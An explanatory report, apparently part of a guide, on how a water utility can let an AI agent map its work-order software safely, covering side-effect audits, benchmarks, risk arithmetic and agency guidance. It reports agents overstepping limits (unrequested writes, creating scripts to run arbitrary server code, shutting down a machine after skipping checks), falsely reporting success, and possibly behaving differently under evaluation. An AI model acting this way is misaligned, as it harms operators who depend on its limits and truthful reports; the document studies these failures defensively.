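Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the tested agent can't see them. But a company has to account for notifications sent from its live software, so it needs to check more than whether its tables changed.

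The utility should check the mail server's log for messages sent during the session and the waiting period, and search them for the numbers of the records the agent touched. It should run the same search on the queues that feed other systems and on those systems themselves, since messages leave a queue once they are delivered. Payments, text messages, exported files and print jobs need their own checks. In a staging copy, the mail catcher and the stand-ins for suppliers already hold lists of what was sent.

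The agent's own report can't replace this work because, as described earlier, it may contain false claims and leave out the effects of business rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that completed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed the checks. Only the stored data revealed the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across 16 tested systems, 650 runs gave an acceptable reply but failed another check.

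### How benchmarks find unwanted changes

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment that compares the whole database after an agent's attempt with the expected one. Its 507 tasks come from five simulated businesses, including a hotel chain and a car insurer. An agent may take any route to the result, but the attempt fails if the database has a missing row, an extra row or a wrong value.

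Li and colleagues had each model attempt every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its attempts, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. The utility should repeat its comparison after every session, because an agent that behaves well in one session can behave badly in the next. On average across 14 models, about a tenth of the failures came from agents that completed a change but left the data wrong, for example by updating the wrong record, and some of these agents reported success.

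On 477 of the tasks, Thinkingbox does not check what the agent tells the user, so an agent passes if it makes the correct change but reports it falsely. Each task also needs a single correct final state, which excludes work with several acceptable results. Read-only exploration fits this design well because the correct final state is the starting state.

Other benchmarks check only whether the requested change exists. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests have this limitation, so they ran the audit of writes mentioned earlier, which covered 5,825 runs. The table gives the counts for terminal agents, which wrote their own API calls, and for MCP agents.

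| What the researchers looked for | Terminal agents | MCP agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two new records where the task asked for one | 2 of 200 tasks | 0 of 200 tasks |
| Any write in a task that asked only for information | 9 of 465 tasks | 2 of 466 tasks |

One of the two runs with a duplicate had counted as a success. In the clearest unrequested write, the task was to read the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token. MCP agents had lower figures, but in 12 tasks they found no suitable tool and created a script that could run any code on the server with the account's rights, so the lower figures don't show that they were more careful.

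These counts are low, but the audit covers only requests, so it can't show what business rules did to the data afterwards. Bechard and colleagues also left out the agents that used a browser, because those agents' logs don't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu. Logs from an agent that explores through the screens have the same problem, which is another reason to compare the data itself.

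A comparison also needs to count records. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks would detect unwanted changes added to correct runs. AppWorld accepted a duplicate payment request because it matched each request to an expected recipient without counting the requests. After Abrich added a check on the number of new records, AppWorld rejected all six duplicates that had passed. When WorkArena checked runs once, after submission, it accepted all 36 that filled in an extra field.

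How often agents make unwanted changes depends heavily on the tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the writes the user authorized in each of 201 e-mail, calendar and ticket tasks, and counts every other write as a violation. Eleven models made unauthorized writes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached their goal. Many of these tasks were ambiguous, and the agent should have asked a question before acting. Excluding the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs falls to 4.1%. All the tasks contain traps, so none of these rates can be used as an estimate for ordinary work.

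### When the comparison runs too late

A check can also fail without anybody noticing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such an error in a program that scored agents on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's scoring function works out the correct result by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution in it, and it doesn't restore the agent's data afterwards. The benchmark's own software records the agent's result before the reset, so it is unaffected. Chen's program scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution. An agent that did nothing except say goodbye therefore passed the database check.

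Chen took the recorded actions from 4,320 runs and replayed them on clean databases. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and the one with the highest original score dropped to third place.

The utility could make a similar mistake in a sandbox. If the program restores the snapshot before it saves the second copy of the data, every session will look harmless. A nightly clean-up script in a staging copy can have the same effect.

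Two rehearsals would expose this. In one, a person changes a priority, creates a duplicate order and sends a test message, and the comparison has to report all three. In the other, nobody does anything, and the comparison should report only changes made by the usual scheduled jobs. Chen used similar tests with known answers and also checked that scoring leaves the data unchanged. When Chen planted defects in scoring functions, the full set of checks caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the defect made a detectable difference. All three misses involved a function that suppressed its own errors. A comparison program that crashes halfway through the tables must therefore report a failure rather than an empty list of differences.

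### What a clean run proves

Suppose the agent makes 8,000 clicks and a sound comparison finds no harmful change. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, but probably not by much. If every click has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of *n* harmless clicks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

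(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The table gives this bound for clean runs of different lengths.

| Clicks without harm | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful changes in another 8,000 clicks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 |
| 8,000 | 0.0375% | 3 |

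Even after 8,000 clicks without a harmful change, the utility should allow for an average of up to about three in the next 8,000. A short trial proves very little because it can easily miss rare errors. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents made unrequested writes in about 1.9% of the tasks that asked only for information. At that rate, a test of 50 such tasks would find no unrequested writes about 38% of the time.

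The bound assumes that the clicks are independent, that they are representative of later clicks, and that the comparison detects every harmful change. Exploration makes all three assumptions less likely to hold.

Controls on the same screen share code and business rules, so they tend to be safe or dangerous together. In the extreme case where all 40 controls on a screen behave alike, 8,000 clicks provide only 200 independent observations, and the bound rises to 1.5%. Mistakes clustered in this way in the attempts to replace the news-feed token, where three models made the same mistake on one task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* allows for clustering by basing its margins of error on the 47 templates behind its 201 tasks.

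Later work may also use the system differently than the explorer did. An explorer that tries each control once spends most of its time on tabs and links, which are very unlikely to do harm. If only 1,600 of the 8,000 controls write data, the bound for a single write is 3/1,600, or about 0.19%. If a gateway refused those writes, the clean result shows that the gateway worked, but not what the writes would have done.

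Changing the model can affect the rate of unauthorized writes as much as changing the task. On the same 201 tasks, the share of runs with unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate also varies with the type of record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports rates of 21 to 22% where the target belonged to a series or had related records in another tool, compared with 9 to 11% in the other tasks. A run with no unauthorized writes on isolated test orders is therefore weak evidence that an agent will avoid them on orders with parts, contractors and child orders attached.

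Incomplete detection weakens the bound predictably. If the comparison would notice only half of all harmful changes, the bound doubles to 0.075%, or six changes in another 8,000 clicks. A utility that compares its tables but never checks the mail log can't estimate what share of harmful changes it would notice.

### Measuring how much the agent found

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, propose a measure called Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, or ECC. It uses a list of *M* checkpoints, which are facts about a system that a competent explorer should discover:

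ECC = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₘ) / *M*

Here, each *x* is 1 if the agent reached that checkpoint during its exploration and 0 if it didn't.

The checkpoints are places, objects and possible actions. Suppose the list for the pump's work order has four tabs, three fields and three actions that save data. An agent that opens all four tabs, inspects two of the fields and carries out two of the actions reaches eight of the ten checkpoints, so its ECC is 80%. Ye and colleagues count an action only if the agent performs it successfully, so an agent with read-only access could score at most 70% on this list.

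The researchers tested seven models in three text-based simulations: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. A program extracted the checkpoints from each simulation's internal data and compared them with the text the model had seen, so no language model had to judge the result. Each model explored for up to 100 steps without a task. It then summarized what it had learned, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with that summary in its prompt. Ye and colleagues call this sequence Explore-then-Act. The last column shows how much the summary changed the small model's success rate.

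| Explorer | Average ECC | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B with extra training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

The explorers with low coverage wrote incomplete or irrelevant notes, and the small model that later used them did slightly worse than it would have without them. Training on tasks reduced coverage. In one example, a model trained this way looked around a bedroom once, reported that it was finished and wrote a summary of general assumptions about households.

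Training can also improve exploration. Ye and colleagues trained two small models on both tasks and exploration, with five task runs for every exploration run. They rewarded task runs for completion and exploration runs for coverage. After this mixed training, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks directly and 79.5% after exploring first. When trained only on tasks, it completed 73.9% directly and 73.5% after exploring. In one example, a model with the mixed training covered 87% of the checkpoints in 49 steps. After failing to pick up a second object, it noted that an agent can carry only one at a time.

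These results are only suggestive for business software. The simulations are small, and an agent can try anything in them without consequences. The exploration prompt even included an instruction to carry out actions and observe the results rather than assume what they do, which would be dangerous in production. Most of the models are small, and current ones would presumably explore more thoroughly. A stronger agent might also need the notes less than Qwen3-4B did. But the utility's own rules aren't in any model's training data, so a good map should still help there.

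### Writing checkpoints for a business system

The utility can assemble a useful list of checkpoints for Maximo, although no program can extract a complete one from the software. The menus, database and workflow definitions supply much of it. Experienced employees can add the surprises, such as the missing requisitions at the southern site. Old support tickets also help because they record what confused people.

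Each checkpoint should be a question with a confirmed answer, such as "Which statuses can follow 'completed'?" The people who write the list should keep it from the agent, which could otherwise search only for those answers. They should also score the finished map, because ECC counts every fact the agent came across, even if its notes omit it or get it wrong.

A single percentage can hide the most important gaps, as in this invented result:

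| Type of checkpoint | On the list | Correct in the map | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Fields and permitted values | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Business rules and effects of saving | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 280 | 240 | 86% |

An agent relying on this map would know only a quarter of the rules that can cause harm, even though the overall score is 86%. The utility should set a separate target for each type, and require the map to include every rule behind a status change before it lets an agent change statuses.

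The list can't include rules that nobody remembers. A second, separate exploration gives a rough idea of how many are missing. If one agent finds 12 rules, another finds 10, and both find the same 8, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the agents have found 14, so about one is missing. This estimate is probably too low, since both agents are likely to overlook the same well-hidden rules.

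Coverage doesn't measure errors in map entries that aren't on the list. To estimate these, a person can check 300 randomly chosen map entries, either against the logged call and its reply or by repeating the trial in the sandbox. If all 300 are correct, the 3/*n* bound applies again, and at most about 1% of the entries are likely to be wrong. The bound's assumptions are easier to meet here than with clicks because random sampling makes the checked entries representative of the map.

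The utility can then test whether the map is useful by giving an agent the same tasks in a sandbox, with and without the map. A few dozen typical tasks, each attempted several times, would be enough to detect a large difference. If the agent does worse with the map, the failed runs should show which entries misled it, and those are the ones to explore again.

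## Choosing an approach for a given system

Most companies will need more than one approach, because each reveals things the others don't. The table compares them for a system like the water utility's.

| Approach | What the agent can discover | Fidelity to production | Remaining risk | Cost and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Fields, stored rules and past effects, but not what a new save does | Exact, except for what the account hides | Disclosure, load, gaps in the permissions | Low: a restricted account or a replica |
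| Staging copy | Effects of saving, including the company's own rules | High at first, lower as the systems drift apart | Messages that escape, personal data in the copy | High: copying, masking, redirecting mail and payments |
| Sandbox | The same effects, with as many repeats as needed | High if built from a copy, lower for a practice instance or simulator | Connections that lead out of the sandbox | High for a full system, low for a vendor's practice instance |
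| Live interface | Screens, options and some error messages, but few effects of saving | Exact | Unintended writes to real records | Moderate: a request filter, a list of allowed controls, supervision |

The choice depends first on whether the company can copy the system together with its own rules. If it can't, it has to combine read-only access with a practice instance and some careful work in the live interface. If it can, and can also save and restore the machines the copy runs on, it can use the copy as a sandbox. In every case, the agent should read production first, because reading takes little effort and shows which trials are still necessary.

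### The expected damage from 8,000 clicks

Suppose the utility skips the copy and lets an agent try all 8,000 controls in production, with a filter that is meant to refuse writes. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show the method:

- 10% of the clicks write data, which makes 800 writes.
- The filter misses 5% of those, so 40 writes reach the live records.
- Nobody can restore 5% of the missed writes, which leaves two irreversible changes.

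On average, the agent makes 8,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2 irreversible changes. If the clicks are independent, it still has about a 14% chance of making none.

| Assumption changed | Missed writes | Irreversible changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 |
| 20% of clicks write data | 80 | 4 |
| The filter misses 1% of writes | 8 | 0.4 |
| The filter misses 20% of writes | 160 | 8 |
| Nobody can restore 20% of the missed writes | 40 | 8 |
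| All three figures are 20% | 320 | 64 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of irreversible changes. The utility can't change how many controls write data, but it can improve the filter and its backups. It can also measure the filter's miss rate by running the filter in a copy of the system and comparing the database before and after. Skipping repeated menus and links saves many hours, but it doesn't reduce the risk if those controls only navigate, because the 800 writes remain.

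The multiplication also assumes that the filter misses serious writes no more often than trivial ones. If 5% of all 800 writes are irreversible, the filter could in the worst case miss exactly those 40. This could happen if the status dialog sends its changes through a WebSocket that the filter doesn't inspect.

Now suppose the agent explores production only through a read-only account, makes its writes in a copy, and finishes with 20 supervised writes in production.

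| Step | What goes wrong | Unwanted effects | Irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the 800 writing controls with a read-only account | A gap in the permissions lets through 1 in 1,000, and nobody can restore 5% of those | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Making the 800 writes in the copy | 1 in 10,000 reaches somebody outside, irreversibly | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Making 20 supervised writes in production | 1 in 100 does more than expected, and nobody can restore 5% of those | 0.2 | 0.01 |
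| Total | | 1.08 | 0.13 |

This route causes about one-fifteenth as many irreversible effects, and the agent also learns what the writes do. Most of the remaining risk comes from the copy. A badly isolated copy can be more dangerous than the live system, because nothing in it restricts the agent's writes. If one in 100 of those writes escaped the copy, the agent would cause eight irreversible effects, four times as many as in production with the filter.

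### When another discovery is worth its risk

A simple rule for a single trial in production is to go ahead only if

*q* × *V* > *p* × *L* + *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the trial reveals something new, *V* is what that knowledge is worth, *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the loss from that harm, and *c* is the effort of preparing and reviewing the trial. *V* can't be higher than the effort of learning the same thing in the easiest safe way, such as asking a colleague.

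Suppose the utility wants to know whether putting an order on hold cancels the technician's appointment. Asking a dispatcher would cost $40 in time, so *V* is at most $40. A trial on a live order has a 90% chance of giving the answer, which makes it worth $36. Reviewing the trial costs $5, and a 1 in 200 chance of wasting a $500 visit adds $2.50. The total is $7.50, so the trial passes. For a control that resembles ten others the agent has already tried, *q* may be only 10%. The trial is then worth $4 but still costs $7.50, so it should not go ahead. As the agent fills in its map, more trials fail the rule.

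The rule becomes unreliable when a rare loss is very large. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that the technician was on the way to a chlorine leak and the delay costs $10 million. This adds $100 to the expected cost, and the trial fails the rule. If the chance is 1 in a million, it adds $10, and the trial passes. Nobody at the utility could tell these two probabilities apart, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take about three million harmless trials to show that the rate is below 1 in a million.

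An average also doesn't show how large a loss the company could suffer. Suppose one in 50 irreversible changes costs $2 million. Exploring production with the filter, at two irreversible changes, then has an expected loss of $80,000 from such cases. But the utility would have about a 96% chance of losing nothing in this way and a 4% chance of losing $2 million or more. A small utility might not survive a loss that a large one could. Customers, who gain little from a better map, may also bear part of the loss.

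The utility should therefore set a limit before it calculates anything. If an action could plausibly injure somebody or cause a loss larger than the company could absorb, the agent should never try it in production. The expected-value rule applies to the remaining actions. The averages are still useful for setting a budget. Under the same assumptions, the route through the copy has an expected loss of about $5,200 from such cases, so the difference of nearly $75,000 would pay for a lot of preparation.

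Published incident counts can't supply the missing probabilities. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, collected for Cyera, which sells security products. It identifies 344 cases in which an agent damaged an organization, 188 of them without an attacker. These counts don't include how many agents were in use. If companies had run 100,000 agents in that period, 188 cases would mean about one for every 530 agents, but with ten million agents the rate would be about one in 53,000. Halamish and Tokarev also think that many cases never become public, so 188 is probably too low.

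The trend has the same problem. The researchers found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when companies were also adopting many more coding agents. The rise could reflect more use, more reporting or more dangerous agents. The breakdown by type covers only 218 cases, which matches neither total, but it gives some idea of what can go wrong. Of those cases, 65 involved deleted data or code, and 23 involved silent errors, such as invented records that passed for real ones. Silent errors are probably the most underreported, because somebody has to notice them first.

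### What the national agencies recommend

The main official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organizations should extend an agent's access and independence in stages, and withdraw them after failures. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until standards mature, the agencies recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

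The advice on low-risk tasks is hard to apply to mapping, because nobody can be sure that a control is low-risk before learning what it does. Taken literally, the advice would confine most trials to copies and sandboxes. The agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production, but they also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. An agent that behaved well in a copy, where asset names and intercepted mail show that it is a test, may be less careful in production. The utility should keep its technical controls in place there, even if the earlier sessions went well.

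The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organizations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and what could go wrong. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a sandbox, network access closed by default, and human oversight. It also recommends a separate identity for each agent and a way to stop the agent immediately, including by cutting off its connection to the model. Formal guidance will replace this advice.

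According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC's advice distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Some agents only make suggestions, some act once a person has approved each step, and some act alone. A company mapping a system can use different levels within one project. For example, it can let the same agent act alone in a sandbox, require approval for each new kind of write in production, and allow only suggestions about a pump controller.

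### The argument over approvals

The agencies put restriction and approval first. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, particularly where they may deal with other companies' services or other users. The case for this is that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens, and may know something the agent doesn't, such as which contractor treats every email as a firm order.

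After running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, a team at Microsoft disagrees in part. The agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The team restricts the agent's permissions and thinks people should review irreversible actions with serious consequences. But it argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. The team would rather put controls where the agent can't reach them and let the agent do more within those limits.

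In one of the team's own incidents, an agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, decided that this one was similar, and shut the machine down. It had permission to do so, and the approval policy didn't cover the path it used. The incident is better evidence that every path needs checking than that approvals don't work. A map entry that calls an action safe should also state the conditions, or a later agent may rely on the entry as this one relied on its memory.

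The team proposes a separate program that would judge each action by what it does, what it affects, and how good the evidence for it is. The program could allow a restart of a test machine that has provably stopped responding, but would hold the same command for a person to review if it targeted an important server and one check was missing. The program is unfinished, and the team gives no error rates for it. For now, the team's agent can read freely, needs approval for every write, and can't delete anything. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

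Still, the objection is reasonable for mapping. If a person needed two minutes to judge each of the utility's 800 writes, reviewing them all would take about 27 hours, and the reviewer's attention would fade long before the end.

The proposed program wouldn't help an exploring agent much in production. One of its three criteria is evidence that an action is necessary, and an agent that presses a button to see what happens has no such evidence, so most of the agent's writes would still go to a person. Moving the trials to an isolated copy of the system solves more of the problem, because the agent can make all 800 writes there without asking. People then have to judge only the few kinds of write that remain uncertain.

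### An order of work

The utility could proceed in five steps, each with a condition for moving on.

1. The agent reads the documentation, and then production's rules, settings and past records through read-only access. The utility moves on when test writes with the agent's account have failed on the screens, through the API and in the database, and when the map lists every known control that saves something.
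2. Administrators prepare a staging copy, or a sandbox built from one. They move on when the copy has passed the tests of its outgoing connections and copied passwords.
3. The agent tries the writing controls in the copy. The utility moves on when the map covers every rule on its checklist that lies behind a status change, and when somebody has explained every difference between the data before and after.
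4. A program compares the copy's configuration with production's, and the agent compares its results with past records. The utility moves on when every difference is either intended or marked in the map.
5. The agent makes a few supervised writes on a test record in production. Before each new kind of write, the agent records what it expects to change, and a person approves the request. The mapping is finished when the results match the predictions and the remaining unknowns don't affect the work planned for the agent.

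The fifth step is optional. If the agent will only change priorities and planned dates, it doesn't need to find out in production what happens when an order closes. Before this step, the utility should also rehearse restoring a backup and make sure somebody is present who can stop the agent.

The conditions apply to moving back as well as forward. If a write in production changes something nobody predicted, the agent should stop, and the utility should return to the third or fourth step to find out why the copy behaved differently. Elapsed time is a poor condition, because two weeks without problems may only mean that the agent hasn't yet tried anything difficult.

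With a well-prepared copy, the third step might take a few days of computing time, but the second could take administrators weeks. If the utility is short of time, it should map fewer screens. Dropping 100 screens that the agent will never use eliminates about half the trials, whereas skipping the outgoing tests saves an hour and removes the main evidence that the copy is isolated.

### Hosted software without a full copy

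If the vendor runs the software and offers no full copy, the second step has to change. The agent can learn the standard behaviour in a practice instance and read the company's own rules in production. An administrator may be able to rebuild the most important rules by hand in the practice instance. Ten rules that control approvals and messages would probably be more useful than 200 that fill in default values.

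For everything else, the agent must rely on past records and on the live interface with write requests blocked. The map will have more gaps, and the utility should accept them rather than fill them by trial and error in production. A company that is still choosing its software can avoid many of these gaps by asking for a test system with its own configuration before it signs the contract.

### Systems that control equipment

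Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power switches. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, sets stricter conditions for these systems. It recommends testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems outside production, which can include real hardware, and entering production only after sufficient testing. Simulated controllers can speed up testing where the physical effects don't matter. People should stay involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. The guidance also states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

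The agencies also prefer that the control network send data out, so that no AI system needs a permanent connection into it. The utility could export pump readings, alarm lists and settings every hour, and the agent could map the exported files with no path to the pumps. The fifth step does not apply to any control that moves equipment. If the utility needs to know what such a control does, an engineer should operate it during planned maintenance and record the result.

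The work-order system is business software, so these rules apply only to its links with the control system. For example, closing a work order might mark a pump as back in service in the control system. The agent should look for such links in the first step, and administrators should cut them in the copy.

A map of a control system also needs more protection than other maps. According to CISA, network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of operating sequences remain valuable to attackers for years. An exploring agent would collect this kind of information, so the utility should store the map the way it stores its engineering drawings and avoid sending it to a model that another company hosts.

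### Small firms

The NCSC's August advice is meant for small and medium-sized organizations as well as large ones, according to *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, an article from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales. The advice bases the choice of controls on the agent's autonomy and how much risk the organization accepts. A small firm often has no administrator who could build a masked copy, and it could be put out of business by a loss that a utility would easily absorb.

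But a small firm also has less to map. Suppose a plumbing company uses 20 screens with 40 controls each, and 10% of the controls write data. At two minutes each, the owner could judge all 80 writes in under three hours, so the objection to approving every write hardly applies.

The firm could begin with the vendor's manual and a free trial account filled with invented customers. For its real account, it could ask the vendor for a read-only user, or export the records, remove any personal data the agent doesn't need, and let the agent study the files. It should also download a backup and check that the file opens. If the product can't restrict the agent's permissions and the firm can't filter the agent's requests, the agent should stay out of the real account, and an employee can make the few changes that need testing.

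Some firms won't need an exploring agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. An employee who has used the same 20 screens for five years could probably write down most of the rules in an afternoon, including those that don't appear on any screen.
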